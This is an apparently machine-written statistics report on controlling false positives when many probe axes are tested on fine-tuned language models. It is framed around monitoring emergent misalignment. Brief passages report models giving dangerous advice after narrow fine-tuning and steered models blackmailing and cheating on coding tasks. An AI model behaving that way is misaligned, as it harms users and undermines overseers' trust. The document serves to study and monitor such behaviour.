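# Controlling false positives when many probe axes are tested on the same fine-tuned models

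## Probe axes, fine-tuned models and the test of a single axis

A probe axis is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for a concept or trait, such as power-seeking or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers can use probe axes to find out how fine-tuning has changed a model. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset, and it can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task it was trained on. Models fine-tuned only on insecure code or harmful medical advice have recommended dangerous actions in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Movement along a power-seeking axis might be a sign of such a change, and measuring it takes far less work than questioning the model at length.

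Adding another axis also takes little work, so researchers usually read dozens or hundreds of axes on the same few fine-tuned models. Each reading is noisy, so among many readings some will look large even if fine-tuning didn't move the models along any of the axes. This is the multiple comparisons problem. Because of it, the strength of the evidence from one large reading depends on how many other axes the researcher tested.

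### How researchers build an axis

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers that later layers work on. In the 7 to 9 billion parameter models common in this research, the list has roughly 3,500 to 4,100 entries, so an activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode many human concepts as directions in this space.

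The usual way to find such a direction is to collect activations from text that shows the trait and from text that shows its opposite, and to subtract one average from the other. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits. For each trait they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) embodying the trait and five contradicting it. For harmlessness, one side told the model that it was a safe, responsible AI, and the other that it had no safety constraints. They combined every system prompt with 30 user questions and recorded the activation at the last token of the input, just before the model would start to answer, in one chosen layer. That made 150 activations per side. The axis is

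$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ are the two averages. Dividing by the length of the difference gives every axis length one, which puts readings on different axes in the same unit.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a variant in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions, so each emotion is contrasted with the rest of the set rather than with a single opposite. They then removed the main components of variation that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

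Axes are more reproducible when they are built from more text. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built axes from matched stories about a concept and its antagonist. They compared two independently built versions of the same axis by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With eight stories per side, the cosine was only 0.39 to 0.47, although those axes already sorted unseen stories fairly well. It rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories, and to above 0.99 when they split their full set of 1,000 per side in half.

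A direction can be reproducible and still be mislabeled. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that the subtraction approximately isolates the intended concept if the two sets of text are otherwise similar on average. In practice, contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax or framing, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the axis may then encode those differences. For emotions, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that simple word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near one another, reproduce most of the evidence that a direction encodes an emotion concept, although directions built from stories did reliably better. Scherbakov and colleagues add that a large reading on one axis may come from a nearby or correlated direction. Statistical testing can therefore help determine whether a model moved along an axis, but not whether the axis is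 labeled correctly.

### Measuring a shift

Researchers read an axis by taking its dot product with an activation, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

$$s = \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

Since $\mathbf{d}$ has length one, $s$ is how far the activation reaches in the axis's direction. This is the projection. The simplest shift is the change in the average projection over training:

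$$\Delta s = s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}$$

Nghiem and colleagues averaged the activation over 115 neutral prompts, none of which mentioned the traits, and then projected the average. Researchers can also compare a fine-tuned model with a model other than the original, so a reported shift is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which model's activation was subtracted.

Raw shifts are also hard to compare between models, because typical activation lengths differ by a factor of about 80 across the four main models in that study. The study therefore divides each shift by the length of the original model's average activation. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) instead measures shifts in standard deviations of the original model's projections across prompts. Its shifts also measure something slightly different, because all the activations come from running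 the original model on the fine-tuned model's answers. In that paper, one fine-tuned model moved by 2.4 standard deviations on an "impolite" axis.

In most of this work, the axis comes from the original model and stays fixed while the model changes, which assumes that the direction still means the same thing after training. Sofroniew and colleagues state this assumption when comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They found higher readings after post-training for emotions such as brooding and gloomy, and lower ones for playful and enthusiastic.

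### From seven axes to a thousand

Nghiem and colleagues flag emergent misalignment during fine-tuning with a monitor built from seven axes: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Anthropic's earlier *Persona vectors* (2025) also covered seven traits, chiefly evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used their axes to monitor and limit personality changes in training. Its pipeline needs only a trait's name and description, and larger sets of axes soon followed.

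Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, compiled 53 traits and sorted them by whether two open-weight models showed a trait by default, showed it only under steering (adding the axis to the model's activations as it writes), or resisted the method. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) extends a steering experiment from six traits to 135 and presents the larger comparison as descriptive, without claiming significance. Researchers used the 171 emotion vectors to track emotional content through transcripts and to test whether it drives behaviour. Steering towards "desperate", for instance, made blackmail and cheating on coding tasks more frequent.

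In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the personas a model can adopt, starting from 275 character roles such as consultant and ghost. The personas varied most along a line between fantastical characters and the default assistant. The researchers used an axis along that line to track models drifting out of character in long conversations, and to keep them in character by limiting how far activations could move. They then repeated the mapping with 240 trait vectors and found a similar main dimension. The number of axes is somewhat ambiguous even here, because a role could yield separate vectors for full and partial role-play, and the analysis ended up with 377 to 463 role vectors depending on the model.

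The set of Scherbakov and colleagues has 1,036 axes, and generating the stories cost about $500, or 48 cents per axis. Fine-tuned models do not get cheaper in the same way, since each one needs its own training run. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers models from four families but uses two seeds for its evaluation, and Nghiem and colleagues used three. The typical study thus has many axes and few repetitions of the training.

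### The running example

The following experiment and its numbers are invented. A team fine-tunes a base model 12 times, each with a different seed, on a narrow dataset of plausible but harmful medical advice. It then repeats the 12 runs with the same seeds and settings on a matched benign dataset, which has the same questions with sound answers. This produces 24 fine-tuned models in 12 pairs. The team measures every model on 40 fixed probe axes, including sycophancy, honesty and power-seeking.

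Real studies use similar designs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code under the same recipe. An experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, with a dataset about extreme sports, is an even closer match. They generated a benign answer to the same prompt for every dangerous answer, and under each seed they drew the same 1,000 prompts for both conditions.

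For seed $i$ and axis $j$, the team computes

$$D_{ij} = s_{ij}^{\text{narrow}} - s_{ij}^{\text{benign}}$$

$D_{ij}$ is the shift relative to the benign model. Both models started from the same base model, so the base model's reading cancels out and $D_{ij}$ is also the difference between their shifts from the base. There are 12 differences on each of the 40 axes, or 480 in all.

Sharing seeds within a pair can remove noise. Suppose one seed happens to put unusual examples late in training, and this pushes both models up the sycophancy axis. The push largely disappears in the subtraction. In general,

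$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the readings in the two conditions across seeds, and $\rho$ is the correlation between paired readings. If the standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance compared with unrelated seeds.

The size of $\rho$ has to be measured in practice. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, ran an economic simulation with 22 shared seeds and found correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of inequality, the paired analysis gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Fine-tuning a language model is a different process, and the correlation could be much lower. If it is zero, pairing doesn't reduce variance, and if it is negative, pairing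 makes the comparison noisier.

### Testing one axis

Suppose the team had planned to look only at sycophancy. The 12 differences on that axis, as percentages of the length of the base model's average activation, are 11, −4, 9, 3, 15, −2, 7, 12, −6, 8, 4 and 3. Nine are positive, three are negative, and the average is 5. The team wants to know whether random variation between seeds could easily have produced an average of 5.

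The null hypothesis is that the true average shift is zero: over all the seeds the team might have used, the harmful dataset moves the model no further along this axis than the benign one does. The alternative is a true average in either direction. The paired t statistic, in the standard form that NIST's *T Test* gives, divides the observed average by an estimate of its own uncertainty:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar{D}_j}{S_j / \sqrt{n}}$$

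Here $\bar{D}_j$ is the mean of the differences on axis $j$, $S_j$ is their standard deviation, and $n$ is the number of pairs of training runs, which is 12 regardless of how many prompts go into each average. For sycophancy, the mean difference is 5 and $S_j$ is 6.56, so the standard error of the mean is $6.56/\sqrt{12} = 1.89$ and $t = 5/1.89 = 2.64$.

If the null hypothesis is true and the differences are independent and roughly normal, then $t$ follows Student's t distribution with $n - 1 = 11$ degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability, under those assumptions, of a $t$ at least as far from zero as the observed one. For $t = 2.64$, it is about 0.023.

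The team compares this with a significance level, $\alpha$, which it should have fixed before seeing the data. By convention $\alpha$ is often 0.05. For 11 degrees of freedom the matching cut-off is 2.201, according to the table *Critical Values of Student's t Distribution*, so the team rejects the null hypothesis if $t$ is above 2.201 or below −2.201. Here $t$ is above 2.201, so the team rejects it. The 95% confidence interval for the true shift runs from 0.8 to 9.2, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the shift very uncertain.

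A false positive is a rejection of the null hypothesis when the true shift is zero. The significance level $\alpha$ sets how often this happens. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, an axis that fine-tuning did not shift will appear shifted in 5% of experiments. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when there is a real shift of a given size. With 12 pairs and $\alpha$ at 0.05, power is about two in three if the true shift is three quarters of the standard deviation of the differences, but only about one in three if it is half the standard deviation. Lowering $\alpha$ makes false positives rarer but also reduces power, unless the team adds training runs.

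The p-value of 0.023 is calculated on the assumption that the true shift is zero, so it cannot give the probability of that assumption. Reading it as a 2.3% chance that the harmful dataset did nothing to sycophancy is therefore wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, reports that mistakes of this sort are common even among people with advanced statistical training.

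*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including the assumption that nobody picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small. A team that read all 40 axes and then wrote up sycophancy because it stood out violates that assumption, even if its 12 differences, $t$ and p-value are exactly the same as those of a team that met the assumption by naming sycophancy in advance.

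## How false positives accumulate as axes are added

If the harmful medical dataset moved the models no further than the benign one on any of the 40 axes, all 40 null hypotheses are true and any effect the team finds is a false positive. If the 40 tests are also independent, about 60% of such experiments will produce at least one p-value as small as sycophancy's 0.023, even though that value looks fairly strong on its own. A team that writes up whichever axis stands out will therefore usually report a false positive.

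### The family-wise error rate

A family is the set of tests over which researchers want to limit errors, which here means the 40 tests of the 40 axes. Let $V$ be the number of true null hypotheses that the team rejects, in other words the number of false positives. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one:

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1)$$

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, derives its value for the simplest case, in which all $m$ null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent. A single test at level $\alpha$ avoids a false positive with probability $1-\alpha$. Because the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all $m$ tests avoid one with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. The remaining probability is the chance of at least one false positive:

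$$P(V \ge 1) = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

For 40 axes and $\alpha = 0.05$, $0.95^{40}$ is about 0.13, so the team has an 87% chance of at least one false positive.

| Axes tested at α = 0.05 | Expected number of false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| 171 | 8.55 | above 0.99 |

Testing even the seven axes of Nghiem and colleagues' monitor this way would carry a 30% risk of at least one false positive. Reading the same seven axes at two layers makes 14 tests and raises the risk to just over 50%. With as many axes as there are emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least one false positive is practically certain.

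The figures in the last column assume that the axes are independent, which is a strong assumption when a team reads them on the same 24 models. Correlation between axes changes those figures, often lowering them, but Hemerik notes that the risk usually remains too high.

### The count, the chance and the share

The expected number of false positives is easier to calculate than the FWER. Each true null hypothesis adds $\alpha$ to it, so the total is $m\alpha$ when all $m$ are true. Expected values add whether or not the tests are independent, so testing 40 axes with true nulls at $\alpha = 0.05$ gives 2 false positives on average.

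The FWER can vary widely for the same average number of false positives. If all 40 axes were the same direction, all 40 tests would reject together in 5% of experiments and none would reject in the rest. The average would still be 2, but the FWER would be only 0.05. With independent tests, 13% of experiments have no false positives, 27% have one, 28% have two and 32% have three or more. Three significant axes out of 40 would then be unsurprising even if fine-tuning moved the models along none of them.

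Readers of a finished paper may care more about what share of the reported shifts is false. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the average of this share. If $R$ is the number of null hypotheses that the team rejects, rightly or wrongly, then the false discovery rate is

$$\text{FDR} = E\left(\frac{V}{R}\right)$$

where $E$ stands for the average over repetitions of the experiment, and the ratio counts as zero when the team rejects nothing.

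The FDR depends heavily on how many axes really moved. In the following table, every real shift is three quarters of the standard deviation of the differences, so a test on 12 pairs detects it about two times in three. The tests are independent and $\alpha$ is 0.05.

| Axes that really moved | Expected true positives | Expected false positives | FWER | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
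| 5 of 40 | 3.3 | 1.75 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 20 of 40 | 13.3 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Going from no real shifts to five hardly changes the FWER, since 35 axes can still produce a false positive. The FDR falls from 0.87 to 0.32 because the reported shifts now include true ones. With 20 real shifts, only about 7% of the reported shifts are false on average, but there is still a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

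In the first row the two rates are equal. If no axis moved, every rejection is false, so the share of rejections that are false is 1 if the team rejects anything and 0 otherwise. The average of that share, which is the FDR, then equals the probability of rejecting anything, which is the FWER. In all other cases, as Benjamini and Hochberg show, the FDR is no larger than the FWER. A method that limits the FWER therefore limits the FDR too, but a method that limits only the FDR can be more lenient and will usually detect more real shifts.

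Whether that leniency is acceptable depends on what the team will do with the results. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the FDR for screening, where researchers want many leads and can tolerate a few false ones. This suits a team that uses the 40 axes to decide which behaviours to examine more closely, because a false lead wastes some follow-up work. The FWER matters more when one error would spoil the conclusion, as it would if the team planned to announce that harmful medical advice makes models more power-seeking and others would act on the claim without further testing.

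Both rates are averages over all repetitions of the experiment, including those in which the team finds nothing, so neither gives the probability that a particular published finding is wrong. In Hemerik's extreme case, every null hypothesis is true and a team rejects one anyway. The probability that it has made an error is then 1, even if its method held the FWER at 0.05. No method can keep the share of false findings low among only those experiments that find something, because that share is always 100% if no axis moved.

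### Weak and strong control

A method controls the FWER at 0.05 if it keeps the FWER at or below 0.05. Under weak control, this is guaranteed only when every null hypothesis in the family is true. Under strong control, it is guaranteed whichever null hypotheses are true. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (2026) writes the strong condition as a limit that must hold for every possible state of the world, which in this report's notation is

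$$P_{\mu}(V \ge 1) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } \mu$$

In the running example, $\mu$ is the list of the 40 true average shifts. Weak control requires the inequality only when all 40 entries are zero.

The difference matters because some methods look reasonable but have only weak control. Suppose the team first tests, at level 0.05, whether anything moved on any axis. If that test rejects, the team then tests each axis separately, again at 0.05. When nothing moved, the first test rejects in at most 5% of experiments, so the FWER is at most 0.05. *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (Bowers, Kim and Chen, 2026) proves the same for longer sequences, in which researchers test a group of hypotheses and split it into smaller groups only if they reject.

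Now suppose that the harmful dataset shifts the honesty axis a lot and leaves the other 39 unchanged. The first test correctly rejects almost every time, so the team goes on to test 39 true null hypotheses at 0.05 each, with no correction for multiple tests. If those tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{39}$, or 86%. The first test was meant to prevent these errors, but it can't do so when the real shift in honesty makes it reject.

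A claim that names an axis therefore needs strong control. "Fine-tuning moved the models along the sycophancy axis" is false if the true shift on that axis is zero, even if the models shifted on others. Weak control limits the risk of a false claim only when the models shifted on no axis at all, and a team that trains a model on harmful advice has good reason to expect a shift on some axis. With weak control alone, the team can conclude that the models shifted on at least one axis, but not which one. For the same reason, *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) treats weak control as generally insufficient in brain imaging, where researchers want to know which regions respond.

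Controlling the FDR also gives weak control of the FWER, since the two rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true, but it does not give strong control. If a team keeps the FDR at 5% and typically reports about 20 axes, around one of them will be a false positive on average, and the method does not show which one.

Strong control is also harder to prove. In August 2026, Bowers and colleagues withdrew a theorem that one version of their procedure had strong control, after an anonymous referee found errors in the paper. An exact counterexample has an FWER of 0.063, above the theorem's bound of 0.05. Their proof of weak control still stands because, when nothing moved, it depends only on the first test. Simpler methods, such as dividing $\alpha$ by the number of tests, have strong control.

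### A dead salmon and an untrained network

The best-known demonstration of what happens without correction comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and rest in each voxel, a small block of the scanned brain.

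Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at an uncorrected level of 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Even at that level, this many tests would produce about eight false positives on average. When the researchers controlled the FWER or the FDR instead, no voxels were significant, even after they relaxed the limit to 0.25.

In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues also found that between 60% and 75% of brain-imaging papers published in five journals in 2008 corrected for multiple comparisons. Many of the rest used a stricter fixed significance level, such as 0.001, with a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues object that researchers apply the same cut-offs to 15,000 voxels as to 45,000, although the number of false positives grows with the number of tests.

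The objection also applies to probe axes. At a fixed level of 0.001, 40 independent tests have an FWER of about 4%. With the 1,036 axes of Scherbakov and colleagues, the FWER would be about 65%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of its trained ones, so the model had learned nothing about language. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They computed each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each component, they tested whether a sentence's position along that direction correlated with whether the review was positive or negative.

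Some of the pairs were significant at 0.05. Someone who saw only those results might have concluded that the network represents sentiment at particular places. The researchers left out any correction to show what an uncorrected analysis returns. The correlations were individually weak, and the researchers do not expect them to remain significant after correction. The setup closely resembles a search over probe axes, which runs one test for each of many directions in the same activations.

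They also call this the easy case, because a correction removes it. In the harder cases, the result is too strong to be an accident of many tests, but a random network gives a similar one. To show this, they trained simple classifiers to predict sentiment from the trained BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. The classifiers beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But when the researchers repeated this with 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

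A random network can do this well because it transforms its input without destroying the information in it. In the parts-of-speech experiment, the representations of individual words already contained much of the information needed, and it survived the random layers. The null hypothesis that a classifier does no better than guessing was therefore false for the untrained networks too, and rejecting it was correct. The mistake was to treat better-than-chance accuracy as evidence that the network had learned something, and a stricter significance threshold would not have prevented it.

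## Which tests belong to one family

Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of tests controls the FWER only if the team counts all of its tests. For 40 axes the threshold seems to be 0.05/40, or 0.00125. But every reading also depends on a layer, a token position and a set of prompts, and a team may well try several of each. With 5 layers, 3 token positions and 2 prompt sets, the team in the running example has 30 readings of every axis, which makes

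$$40 \times 5 \times 3 \times 2 = 1{,}200$$

tests on the same 12 pairs of models.

### Tests that stay out of the paper

Suppose the harmful dataset moved the models along none of the axes. For each axis, the team keeps the reading with the smallest p-value and drops the other 29. It then reports 40 results and corrects for 40. If the 1,200 tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them falls below 0.00125 is

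$$1-(1-0.00125)^{1200} \approx 0.78$$

although the team believes it is 5%. Readings from neighbouring layers usually resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower. If the 30 readings of an axis varied only as much as five independent ones would, it would be about 22%. Dividing by 1,200 gives a threshold of about 0.00004 and keeps the FWER at or below 5% whatever the correlation.

The 1,160 discarded readings count in this calculation even if the paper doesn't mention them, because the team searched through them. Searching can make even the test of a single axis unreliable. If the team planned to test only sycophancy but tried all 30 readings, and these were independent, the smallest p-value would be 0.023 or lower in half of all experiments without a real shift. The count also includes axes the team built and dropped, comparison models it tried, and tests it ran before adding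 more seeds.

A team can choose its settings without adding tests to the family if the choice doesn't depend on the data it later tests. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, studied how asking a model for one style changes other aspects of its answers. To correct such changes by steering, they tried seven layers, picked the best on a set of validation messages, and measured its effect on 160 other messages. With probe axes, the team could pick the layer where each axis best separates unseen texts in the base model, before measuring any fine-tuned model. This choice can't favour a layer where the 12 pairs differ by chance.

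Disclosing a search also helps readers, even when nobody can calculate an exact correction from it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with rewards assigned by coin flip, to see how far a model can improve when the reward contains no information about which answers are correct. Mao and colleagues report that 1,224 exploratory runs guided their settings. In a later study, 5 of 15 coin-flip runs improved by more than ten percentage points when the model wrote four answers per question, and none of 15 did when it wrote eight. In the exploratory runs, the rates of improvement were almost equal, at 11.4% and 10.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore don't claim that smaller groups of answers are better in general, a conclusion a reader could easily have drawn without the exploratory figures.

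### The dispute over what to count

A family is the set of tests over which a team limits its errors. Statisticians disagree about which tests belong in a family, and some reject corrections altogether.

The strictest answer is to count every test the team tried as one family. It assumes that an error rate describes a whole procedure, and that any of the 1,200 tests could have become the headline if it had come out significant. But it is hard to know where to stop, because the same team may have tested other axes on other models last year, and "every test" would seem to include those too. Whether the sycophancy result counts as significant would also depend on whether the team published its 40 axes in one paper or in four. A defender can reply that the family includes only tests that could have led the team to claim that this dataset shifts these models, which excludes last year's tests.

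Rubin (2021), in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, argues that the need for a correction depends on the claim being made. In disjunction testing, one significant result out of several is enough to support the claim, as in "fine-tuning moved the models along at least one of these axes". Rubin requires a correction here because every extra test is another chance to make that claim wrongly. He requires none in conjunction testing, where every result must be significant, or in individual testing, where each result supports only its own claim. In individual testing, for example, running 39 other tests does not change how often a sycophancy test rejects a true null hypothesis.

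This last step is valid for an axis that the team fixed beforehand. It's much weaker if the team chooses which claim to make after looking at 40 results. The team would have written a similar paper about any axis that stood out, so its claim amounts to a disjunction, that at least one of the 40 axes moved. A supporter of individual testing can avoid this problem by publishing all 40 results as separate claims. Readers then know that about two of them would be significant by chance if nothing had moved.

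Rothman (1990), in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, objects to routine correction in principle, arguing that it treats chance as the default explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas empirical science assumes that nature follows regular laws. Correction also makes researchers miss real effects, and Rothman would rather have them pursue some leads that turn out to be wrong. The first point has some force here, since training on harmful medical advice very probably changes something in the model. But strong control doesn't depend on chance explaining everything, since it holds however many axes really moved. As for wrong leads, reading another axis takes little work, while checking one lead properly takes a new set of training runs. Without any correction, a team can produce leads much faster than anyone can check them.

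Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, replace the correction with a multilevel model. They regard exact zeros as rare, and worry more about getting the sign of an effect wrong or exaggerating its size. A multilevel model estimates all the shifts together and pulls each one towards their common average. In the simplest version,

$$\hat{\theta}_j = \hat{\mu} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\bar{D}_j - \hat{\mu})$$

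where $\bar{D}_j$ is the observed average shift on axis $j$, $\hat{\mu}$ is the average over all axes, $s$ is the standard error of one axis, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true shifts across axes. The model estimates $\tau$ from how much more the 40 observed shifts vary than noise alone would explain.

For sycophancy, the observed shift is 5 and the standard error is 1.89. Suppose the average shift over all axes is zero and every axis has the same standard error. If the true shifts vary a lot across axes, with $\tau = 4$, the estimate shrinks only to 4.1, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 7.4. If they hardly vary, with $\tau = 1$, it shrinks to 1.1, with an interval of about −0.6 to 2.8. The other 39 axes therefore affect the conclusion about sycophancy because we use them to estimate how large a typical real shift is, and no significance threshold has to change.

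The simple model's weak point is its assumption that the true shifts all come from one bell-shaped distribution. If honesty really shifted by 8 and nothing else moved, the model would estimate $\tau$ at about 1.3 and shrink an observed shift of 8 to about 2.5. A distribution with heavier tails, which allows for a few large exceptions, reduces this problem. The simple model also treats the errors on different axes as independent, which is doubtful when all the readings come from the same 24 fine-tuned models. It doesn't guarantee an FWER of 5% either, although Gelman and colleagues don't aim for that guarantee.

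### A planned axis and a selected one

How much these differences matter depends on how the team chose sycophancy as the axis to report. In one version, the team names sycophancy before training, along with one layer, token position and prompt set, and reads the other 39 axes out of curiosity. In the other, the team reads 40 axes with one setting each and publishes only sycophancy because it had the smallest p-value. Both versions have the same data and the same p-value of 0.023.

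| Approach | Sycophancy named in advance | Best of 40, reported alone |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything tried | Not significant at 0.00125 | Not significant at 0.00125 |
| Correct according to the claim (Rubin) | Significant at 0.05 | Not significant at 0.00125 if the claim is a disjunction |
| Do not correct (Rothman) | Report with the other 39 results | Readers lack the other 39 results |
| Multilevel model (Gelman and colleagues) | Estimate depends on the other 39 | Nothing to estimate $\tau$ from |

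Correcting according to the claim is the most reasonable approach for the planned axis. If the p-value had been 0.4 for sycophancy and 0.001 for honesty, the team could not have presented honesty as its planned result. The 39 exploratory tests therefore gave the team no extra chances to make a false claim about its planned axis, so sycophancy can be its own family. The exploratory axes form a second family, with a threshold of 0.05/39.

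Testing two families at 5% each can raise the risk of at least one false positive in the paper to 10%. A team that wants 5% for the whole paper can split it unequally, for instance 4% for sycophancy and 1% for all the other axes together. Sycophancy would still pass with its p-value of 0.023, and each exploratory axis would need a p-value below about 0.00026. The team must choose the split before seeing the results.

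None of the approaches supports the best-of-40 result as published. Even Rothman's policy depends on readers seeing the results that did not stand out, and the multilevel model needs those results as data. So a useful working rule is to put into one family all the tests that could have led the team to make the same claim, including any it doesn't report.

### Families in recent papers

Cho and colleagues asked eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as friendly or professional, in two kinds of conversation. Another model judged whether each answer also changed on the other 12 styles. This gives 13 × 12 = 156 tests for each combination of model and conversation type, and 2,496 tests across all 16 combinations. They corrected each set of 156 separately, with a threshold of 0.05/156, or 0.00032. Of the 1,798 effects that were significant at 0.05, 1,347 passed this threshold.

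This choice fits claims such as "asking this model to be friendly makes it less professional in everyday conversation". It also fits how they selected effects for further experiments, picking one from each set. But it limits the risk of error to 5% only within each set. If the 16 sets were independent and nothing had changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. A claim that some model shows some side effect would therefore need all 2,496 tests in one family.

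The correction also removed one of the 16 selected effects. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to be professional seemed to make it less friendly in task-oriented conversations, with a p-value of 0.0025. After correction for 156 tests, the adjusted p-value was 0.39. In task-oriented conversations, only six styles were eligible as the requested style, so one could argue for a family of 72 tests, but the effect would fail there too. (A second selected effect had already failed before any correction for the number of tests, once the analysis stopped treating answers to the same message as independent.)

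*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) groups tests "by their claims, not by convenience". Its score measures whether a model given a neutral prompt behaves more as if it had been told to reason step by step or to answer directly. The 16 tests behind the main claims form one family, and 24 checks that leave out parts of the score form another. The researchers corrected with Holm's procedure, a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. Seven of the 16 main results were significant before correction and six after.

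The result that lost significance was a control, a set of one-step arithmetic questions on which the score should have shown no effect. Its p-value went from 0.046 to 0.46. Correcting for a large family makes the main findings harder to establish, but it also makes controls easier to pass. Singh and colleagues rightly warn that a non-significant control does not show a true score of zero. They add that "no p-value adjustment changes what the test is a test of". Their tests treat questions as the unit of replication, so the results generalise to other questions. Similarly, if the team tested its shifts across prompts instead of training runs, the results would not be evidence about new runs, whatever family it chose.

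Mao and colleagues chose their families after seeing the results. They applied Holm's procedure within seven families of 10 to 150 tests and also reported a correction over all 290 tests. They state that these corrections account for the listed tests but not for earlier choices of protocol and hypothesis. They prepared a separate family of six tests before its experiment began.

Their data also show that the size of a family can determine in advance whether a result can be significant. After coin-flip training, models from a later stage of pre-training scored 17 percentage points higher than models from an earlier stage, on average over eight seeds. The p-value came from a test that flips the signs of the paired differences in every possible way. With eight pairs, the smallest p-value this test can give is $2/2^8 = 0.0078$, which is what they got. Correcting for their family of 12 tests raised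 it to 0.094. In a family of six it would have been 0.047. With the 12 pairs of the running example, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00049, which can pass a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level for up to 102 tests. This test can therefore give a significant result in a family of 40 axes, but not in a family of 1,200.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, also chose a family after the results were known, and says so openly. The study measured how quickly a monitor detects a change in a safety classifier's inputs, using four classifiers and five kinds of change. Leong applied Holm's procedure to eight highlighted comparisons, of which seven remained significant, and treated some other tests as descriptive without correcting them. Four classifiers and five kinds of change make 20 combinations, which already allow 190 pairwise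 comparisons. If the eight were highlighted because they stood out among these, correcting for only eight is too lenient. Readers can't work out how many comparisons the correction should have covered.

A replication of subliminal learning gives a reason not to correct for multiple tests. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference, for example for eagles, from number sequences written by another model that has this preference. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tests preferences for animals, actors and politicians, with five fine-tuning seeds per condition. Following the original study, it does not correct across these targets, because it claims only that preferences transfer broadly and counts each animal or person as one replication of that claim. It warns against reading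 a single interval as an independently significant test.

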